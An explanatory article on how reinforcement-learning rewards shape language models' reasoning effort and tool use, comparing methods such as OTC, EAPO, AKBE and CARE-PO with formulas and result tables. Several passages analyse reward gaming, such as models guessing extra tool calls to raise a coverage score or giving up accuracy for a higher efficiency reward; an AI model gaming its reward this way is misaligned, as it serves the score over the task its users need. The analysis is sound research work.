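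OpenAI has not published how it trains its models to follow these settings. Thinking Machines has published part of its method, which Raschka summarizes. During training, the instructions stated the desired effort, and the reward charged more per token when the effort was low. The exact formula isn't public, but Raschka thinks it was probably close to

correctness − λ(e) × tokens,

where e is the effort and λ(e) is the price per token. Suppose 2,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. The model should continue if the price is below 5 points per thousand tokens and stop if it is higher. Berant and colleagues used the same approach when they told a model the price of a clarifying question.

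Kimi K3's developers used budgets instead. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and any answer that exceeded the budget −1. Suppose a model near its limit has no answer yet, and continuing will either produce a correct answer in time, with probability c, or exceed the budget. Continuing then earns 2c − 1 on average, while a blind guess earns about 0, so the model should continue only if c is above one half. The developers trained separate versions with different budgets and then combined them into one model.

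Training with a tight budget can also leave a model unable to benefit from a larger one. For the earlier Kimi K2.5, the developers alternated between training periods with and without a budget, and applied the budget to a problem only once the model solved it often enough. According to Raschka, this method reduced token use by 25% to 30% in a test on a related model, with little change in its scores.

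An effort setting guides the model but doesn't limit how many tokens it uses. Users can set a separate hard limit on total output, which includes the reasoning. OpenAI warns that a model may reach this limit before it writes any visible answer, and the user still pays. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

In the guessing game in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used between 30,000 and 61,000 tokens of reasoning in a single call and hit its 64,000-token limit before finishing its answer. Raising the limit didn't help, because the reasoning grew to fill it. At medium effort, the model did better than two competing models did at high effort.

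Users can also cause overuse by how they word a request. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) gave Kimi K3 six programming tasks, and it completed all six every time. Asking for deep thinking increased its reasoning about 15-fold, from a median of only 55 tokens. Anthropic suggests similar phrases to developers who want Claude to think more, but advises them to compare token use and answer quality with and without the phrase before relying on it.

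## Language models deciding when to call a tool

A language model can't work out a fact it never learned, however long it reasons, so it may need a tool to look the fact up. To call a tool, the model writes a request, such as a search query, a short program or a database lookup. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there.

Tool calls take time and often money. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that the result also stays in the model's context, so the model has to process it again at every later step.

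A tool call can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that depended on when Arline Burks Gant died. The model answered correctly from memory when it had no search engine. When it had one, it searched for Gant, received passages about a Barbara Stoddard Burks, guessed that the two were the same person and got the answer wrong.

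Language models often make unnecessary tool calls. Ye and colleagues used a language model to examine 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long research tasks. It judged that 68% of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. The most common kind of unnecessary call returned nothing new and did the least harm. Wrong answers were more closely associated with repeated calls and with clues that the Qwen models found but did not follow up.

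### Why calls multiply during training

Developers often train models to use tools by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a search that raises the chance of a correct answer from 95% to 96% is worth making, however much time or money it takes. The model also isn't penalized for a search that doesn't help.

Chen, Zong and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-4B this way on questions that require several facts. It made about 320 searches per batch of questions at first and more than 370 by step 300. The researchers also tracked questions that the model had answered correctly at step 20 with zero, one or two searches. By step 240, the model searched more in all three groups, and misleading search results had led it to answer some of the questions incorrectly.

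Extra tool calls can be worthwhile. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), calls rose from below one to about one per attempt at the number puzzle Countdown, and accuracy rose too. Calls can also fall even when the reward doesn't penalise them. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that a model with tools for examining images made about 0.63 calls per question at the start of training and 0.10 to 0.12 at the end. A reward based only on the answer doesn't favour more or fewer calls in themselves, so whether calls rise or fall depends on how much they help.

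Rewarding a model for making expected calls can encourage it to make extra ones. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on multi-step jobs in simulated services such as banking and email. Part of the reward was coverage, the share of expected calls that the model made in a valid order. Suppose a model has made three of a job's four expected calls. Any further call might be the fourth, and a wrong guess doesn't lower coverage, so the model has an incentive to keep guessing. The researchers therefore added a penalty for excess calls.

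### Rewarding fewer calls only when the answer is correct

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, introduced a method called OTC, for Optimal Tool Calls. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of calls:

reward = correctness × r.

Let m be the number of calls in an attempt, and n the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. After some simplification, the factor is

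r = cos(πm/(2m + c)) if n is 0, and

r = sin(πm/(m + n)) otherwise.

The constant c controls how quickly the reward falls. The researchers set it to the maximum number of calls, which was 4 in their search experiments. The table shows the reward for a correct answer.

| Calls in the attempt | Fewest so far: 0 | Fewest so far: 1 | Fewest so far: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | – |
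| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The empty cells are combinations that can't occur, because a correct attempt with fewer calls lowers n. This version is for GRPO. The PPO version always uses the cosine formula, because PPO makes only one attempt at a question at a time.

Wang and colleagues multiply a reward for correctness by a reward for making few tool calls, so a wrong answer earns 0 however few calls the model makes. When they added the two parts instead, the model earned more by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Some versions of the reward also give credit for a well-formatted answer, and in those versions fewer calls earn slightly more even when the answer is wrong.

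The model can still earn more reward by giving up some accuracy. Suppose it is right 90% of the time with one search and 80% without. If n is 0, searching earns 0.87 × 0.9 = 0.78 on average and not searching earns 0.80, so the model does better by not searching, even though its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward preserves accuracy in theory, but their argument concerns an ideal model that can answer every question correctly.

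### Accuracy, calls and productivity

The researchers also introduced tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, which the table shows as correct answers per 100 calls. The table compares OTC with two methods that train on the final answer alone. Search-R1 is a standard way to train models to search, and ToRL is its equivalent for running code. Natural Questions (NQ) usually takes one search, HotpotQA usually takes several, and AIME is the maths competition.

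| Model and test | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, OTC | Calls, answer only | Calls, OTC | Productivity, answer only | Productivity, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, PPO, NQ | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 | 13.6 | 42.9 |
| 7 billion, PPO, HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 | 10.2 | 26.2 |
| 3 billion, PPO, NQ | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 | 23.2 | 35.1 |
| 3 billion, GRPO, NQ | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 | 28.3 | 44.0 |
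| 7 billion, GRPO, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 52.4 |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on these tests with less than half the calls. The smaller models' results were mixed.

Productivity can rise even when accuracy falls. In the third row, it rose by half while accuracy fell by nearly 5 points. In an extreme case, a model that makes one call across 100 questions and answers 10 correctly has a productivity of 1,000.

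*AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a rival method, cites a 14.2% drop in accuracy as evidence against OTC. This matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in the last row, a difference of one problem out of 30. The rival method gained 6.6 percentage points on AIME 2024, or two problems, with 44.4% fewer calls.

### When a penalty teaches a model to avoid tools

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training can stop a model from exploring its tools. The model then falls into the non-use trap, learning to avoid tools instead of learning when they help.

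They didn't test OTC, but Ye and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models with it. The 27-billion-parameter model had almost stopped calling tools after step 300, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models didn't collapse this way. Because the collapse came late, it doesn't show that an early penalty caused it. Once the model makes no calls in any attempt at a question, GRPO has no attempts with calls to compare against, as when models settle on one mode of thinking.

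Before it collapsed, the largest model completed 52.1% of GAIA tasks with 5.57 calls per task, while the untrained model completed 51.3% with 10.66. The 4-billion-parameter model also kept its success rate on GAIA, but its success rate on HotpotQA fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as its calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question.

The alternative from Chen, Tang and colleagues is called EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization). It makes 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them without tools, so the model always gets some evidence of what it can do unaided. The reward is

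correctness × [d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(m − n))],

where d is the share of the 16 attempts that failed and β, set to 1, controls the size of the penalty. As in OTC, m is the number of calls and n is the fewest in a correct attempt, but n covers only the current 16 attempts. An attempt without calls never incurs the penalty.

The next table gives the reward for a correct answer with one call when another attempt succeeded with none.

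| Share of attempts that succeed | EAPO | OTC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.87 |

EAPO therefore preserves the incentive to call a tool on hard questions. Suppose a search raises the chance of success from 9% to 10%. Searching earns an average reward of about 0.094 under EAPO and 0.087 under OTC, compared with 0.09 for not searching, so searching is the better choice only under EAPO. But EAPO's penalty is milder than OTC's only when fewer than about a fifth of attempts succeed.

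On easier questions, a lucky guess can make EAPO's penalty discourage useful calls. Suppose the model searches in 14 of the 16 attempts and answers correctly each time, and guesses without tools in the other two and gets one right. Each correct search now earns 0.41, slightly below the average of 0.42, so training makes searching a little less likely. Under OTC, each search would earn 0.87, above an average of 0.82.

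Tests of EAPO covered five sets of maths problems and four sets of questions that require looking up facts. Compared with ordinary GRPO, EAPO raised average performance by 10.45% on Qwen2.5-3B, 7.27% on Qwen2.5-7B and 9.69% on Llama3.1-8B, and reduced tool calls by 18.33%, 18.33% and 24.59% respectively. The performance gains are relative, worth about 4 or 5 points on the Qwen models.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the entire reduction in tool calls came from the factual questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On maths they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The trained model still called a tool about once per problem on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, and got 92.0% right. The original model had scored 90.2% without tools. Chen, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests concentrate on hard problems and that measuring overuse will require a test set that ranges from easy to hard.

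Some of EAPO's accuracy gain has little to do with saving calls. The method also gives extra weight in training to words the model was unsure of in correct answers and words it was sure of in wrong ones. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on MATH from 90.0% to 86.6%. Removing the penalty lowered it less, to 87.6%, but raised calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49.

Another way to protect exploration is to separate the goal of solving the task from the goal of making fewer tool calls. Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Act Wisely* so that their model would learn to solve tasks first, much as delaying the fuel penalty lets a robot learn to walk before it learns to save fuel. They report that tool calls fell by orders of magnitude while accuracy rose.

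### Comparing answers with and without tools

AKBE (Agentic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement), the method of Chen, Zong and colleagues, does not change the reward for the final answer. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts with a search engine and 8 without. A question counts as answerable from memory if at least one of the 8 attempts without search is correct. The researchers then select one attempt for the model to imitate.

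| Any correct attempt with search? | Any correct attempt without search? | Attempt to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The correct one with the fewest searches |
| Yes | Yes | A correct one without search |
| No | Yes | A correct one without search |
| No | No | None |

Training minimizes

GRPO loss − λ × Σ log π(y*|q),

where π(y*|q) is the probability that the model gives the selected attempt y* in response to question q. The second term therefore makes the selected attempts more likely. The researchers set λ to 0.05, and accuracy dropped sharply when it was above 0.2.

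AKBE was tested on seven sets of questions. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle need several steps, while NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA typically need one search. The baselines were two prompting methods (ReAct and Search-o1), two methods that reward the answer (R1-Searcher and Search-R1), two that change the reward (OTC and β-GRPO), and a version of AKBE with fixed training examples. On Qwen3-4B, AKBE's average accuracy was 1.85 points higher than Search-R1's, with 18% fewer calls and about 25% higher productivity.

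| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, several steps | Calls | Productivity | Accuracy, one search | Calls | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.40% | 3.16 | 14.33 | 54.97% | 1.41 | 38.99 |
| OTC | 41.27% | 2.06 | 20.03 | 54.90% | 1.02 | 53.83 |
| AKBE | 46.82% | 2.60 | 18.01 | 55.90% | 1.16 | 48.19 |

The gains in the table are smaller than 1.85 points, apparently because its averages give larger tests more weight. The 1.85-point average weights all seven tests equally, including Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. AKBE gained 4.8 points on Bamboogle, or six questions. Without Bamboogle, the average gain would be about 1.4 points.

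OTC had the highest productivity on both kinds of question, but lost about 4 points of accuracy on multi-step questions. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, losing about 2.5 points on multi-step questions and almost none on the others.

AKBE can suppress useful searches too. When the researchers removed the examples in which the model needed to search, leaving only answers from memory to imitate, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to 43.56%, below Search-R1. Another version, which trained the model to avoid bad attempts as well as imitate good ones, did well at first but collapsed after step 150. The researchers suggest that good and bad attempts had so much in common that the model learned to avoid tool calls in general.

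The test of what the model knows is also lenient, since one correct answer in eight attempts is enough to pass. A model that guesses correctly 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing. Of the questions that counted as known, 17% to 18% had exactly one correct answer. On these, the model learns to imitate an answer to a question it usually gets wrong, though the small λ limits the damage.

### Can a count separate needed calls from redundant ones?

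Chen, Zong and colleagues claim that rewards based on the number of calls can't distinguish needed calls from redundant ones. They argue that a model trained on such a reward learns to make fewer calls of both kinds.

Wang and colleagues could reply that OTC rewards a low search count only when the answer is correct. It compares attempts at the same question, and if the model can answer only by searching, every attempt that earns a reward includes a search. AKBE also relies on a count when it selects the correct attempt with the fewest searches. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, OTC lost almost no accuracy on questions that need one search.

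When the model already knows the answer to a question, OTC can detect that no search was needed only if the model happens to answer without one, and standard training produces few such attempts. AKBE and EAPO solve this problem by having the model make some attempts without tools.

OTC's larger weakness is that it can favour fewer searches even when more would improve accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 45% of the time with one search and 60% with three. Since one search sometimes works, n is 1, and three searches earn an average of 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.42, less than the 0.45 for one. This would explain why OTC loses accuracy mainly on questions with several steps. AKBE might also select a lucky one-search attempt for the model to imitate, but its main reward still favours three searches by 0.60 to 0.45.

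### Uncertainty before and after a call

A designer can try to measure whether each call was useful instead of counting calls. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' uncertainty about their next words before and after each call. On average, uncertainty fell after calls that a language model judged useful and rose after those it judged useless. But one of the two models became slightly more uncertain even after useful searches.

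They designed two rewards around this signal. The outcome version is

F1 × (calls that lowered uncertainty)/(all calls),

where F1 measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. An answer without calls earns F1 alone. The process version instead gives each call its own reward, which is F1 plus a bonus if uncertainty fell.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|
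| Ordinary GRPO | 38.93% | 1.97 |
| Outcome version | 37.77% | 1.64 |
| Process version | 42.39% | 3.99 |

The outcome version made 17% fewer calls than GRPO and was slightly less accurate. The paper's headline 72% reduction is relative to an average of several baselines. The process version was more accurate but doubled the number of calls, which suits a designer who cares more about accuracy than about making fewer calls.

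Under the outcome version, a model whose only call leaves it less certain earns 0 even if it then answers correctly, the same as for a wrong answer. This version can also reward unnecessary calls. If one of a model's two calls lowers its uncertainty, it earns half of its F1 score, and a third call that also lowers its uncertainty raises this to two thirds.

A fall in uncertainty also doesn't measure the value of information, which depends on whether a result could improve the answer. A search that confirms a fact the model already knows may lower its uncertainty and earn full credit. In the Burks case, the misleading passages could have made the model more confident in its mistake, though multiplying by F1 means a completely wrong answer earns nothing.

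Li and colleagues report higher accuracy than OTC on three sets of questions (38.83% compared with 29.93%), but with more tool calls (2.24 compared with 1.76). They took OTC's results from its own paper and gave their own models extra training on examples first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

### An allowance for extra calls

Abdelaziz and colleagues kept their coverage reward and added a penalty that applies only beyond an allowance. If a job has g expected calls, the model can make B = g + g/2 calls, rounded up, without losing anything. After that, the penalty is

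0.5 × (calls − B)/B,

and the total reward counts it at a weight of 0.15. A job with four expected calls allows six. A model that makes nine has a penalty of 0.25, or about 0.04 points of total reward.

This reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. In this example, each call over the allowance loses 0.0125 points, while supplying a missing call adds 0.125 through coverage. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, another guess is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

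The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B with different penalties and tested it on three benchmarks for tool use.

| Penalty | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an allowance | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without an allowance | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On the first two benchmarks, a penalty with no allowance was worse than no penalty. Abdelaziz and colleagues explain that a strict budget discourages the extra calls that complicated jobs often need to explore or gather information.

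The training data also included 1,122 requests, about 8% of the examples, for which the right response was to make no call. On these, the model earned 1 point for making no call and 0 otherwise. After training, Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL tasks with a missing function rose from 14.0 to 29.0. The reward for making no call may have helped, but so may 1,500 other examples that trained the model to ask for clarification, and the researchers didn't test either separately.

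### One known question and one unknown

Two examples from Chen, Zong and colleagues show how these rewards differ. Their model could name Die Antwoord as the group behind the album *Donker Mag* without searching, but it searched anyway when it had the chance. When the question was which investor the Baupost Group had asked to run its hedge fund, the model wrongly answered Warren Buffett without a search and correctly answered Seth Klarman with one.

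The table assumes that the model always answers the album question correctly and can answer the investor question only by searching.

| Reward | Album, no search | Album, one search | Investor, no search | Investor, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OTC | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| EAPO | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| AKBE | 1, and the model imitates it | 1 | 0 | 1, and the model imitates it |
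| Uncertainty, outcome version | 1 | 1 if uncertainty falls, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 if uncertainty falls, otherwise 0 |
| Allowance, with one expected search | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Reward for making no call | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

OTC, EAPO and AKBE all favour the right behaviour on both questions, provided that the model sometimes answers the album question without searching. The rewards in the last two rows depend on how the designer labelled each question, not on what the model knows. Neither checks the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward by searching for an answer it already knows or by guessing Warren Buffett. These rewards make more sense for tasks such as moving money between accounts, which require tool calls whatever the model knows.

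### When the model's knowledge changes

A model may learn facts during training that it previously had to look up. AKBE repeats its comparison at every step, so it can stop encouraging a search once the model can answer without one. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions the model could answer both with and without search rose by 4.2 percentage points between early and late training, while the share it couldn't answer either way fell by 5.8 points.

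Fixed examples don't adapt to such changes. Chen, Zong and colleagues created one set of examples with a fully trained model and used it on a new model from the start of training. The examples trained the new model to answer from memory before it had learned the facts. On multi-step questions, it made fewer calls than with ordinary AKBE (2.45 compared with 2.60) but was less accurate (45.84% compared with 46.82%).

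OTC's record of the fewest calls, n, can fall as the model learns but never rise. If the model guesses an answer correctly once, or knows it and later forgets it, n stays at 0 and a necessary search earns 0.87 instead of 1. That search still earns much more than a wrong guess, so the model can recover. EAPO recalculates n from each group of attempts, so an old guess has no lasting effect.

Ye and colleagues object that a standard based on the model's own attempts tightens as those attempts get shorter, which may push the model towards making no calls. Their method, CARE-PO, fixes a budget for each task before training. A language model reduces a successful attempt to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget, B. At the normal setting, a correct answer earns

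1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − u),

where u is the number of calls divided by B, plus the share of the required evidence that the model didn't find. Repeated calls count twice. The tanh function keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Correct answer with a budget of 3 | u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One call that finds all the evidence | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| Three calls that find all the evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Six different calls that find all the evidence | 2 | 0.62 |
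| No calls | 1 | 1.00 |

The last row protects against collapse because a model earns no extra reward for skipping research. It also rewards a model that has learned the answer more for looking it up efficiently than for relying on memory. To discourage collapse further, the researchers added the original successful attempt to each group, so GRPO always had at least one attempt with calls to compare.

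None of the three models collapsed. At the low-effort setting, the 27-billion-parameter model completed 57.4% of GAIA tasks with 5.20 calls, completing more tasks with fewer calls than OTC. The 9-billion-parameter model made 59% fewer calls than before training, with almost no change in its success rate. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, which needs fewer steps, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. A language model judged that 21% of the calls the 9-billion-parameter model had stopped making on GAIA were necessary.

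Facts can also change after training. Chen, Zong and colleagues used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so an answer that was correct at the start of training stayed correct. A model trained this way may learn to answer from memory when asked who runs a company, and keep doing so instead of searching after that person has left.
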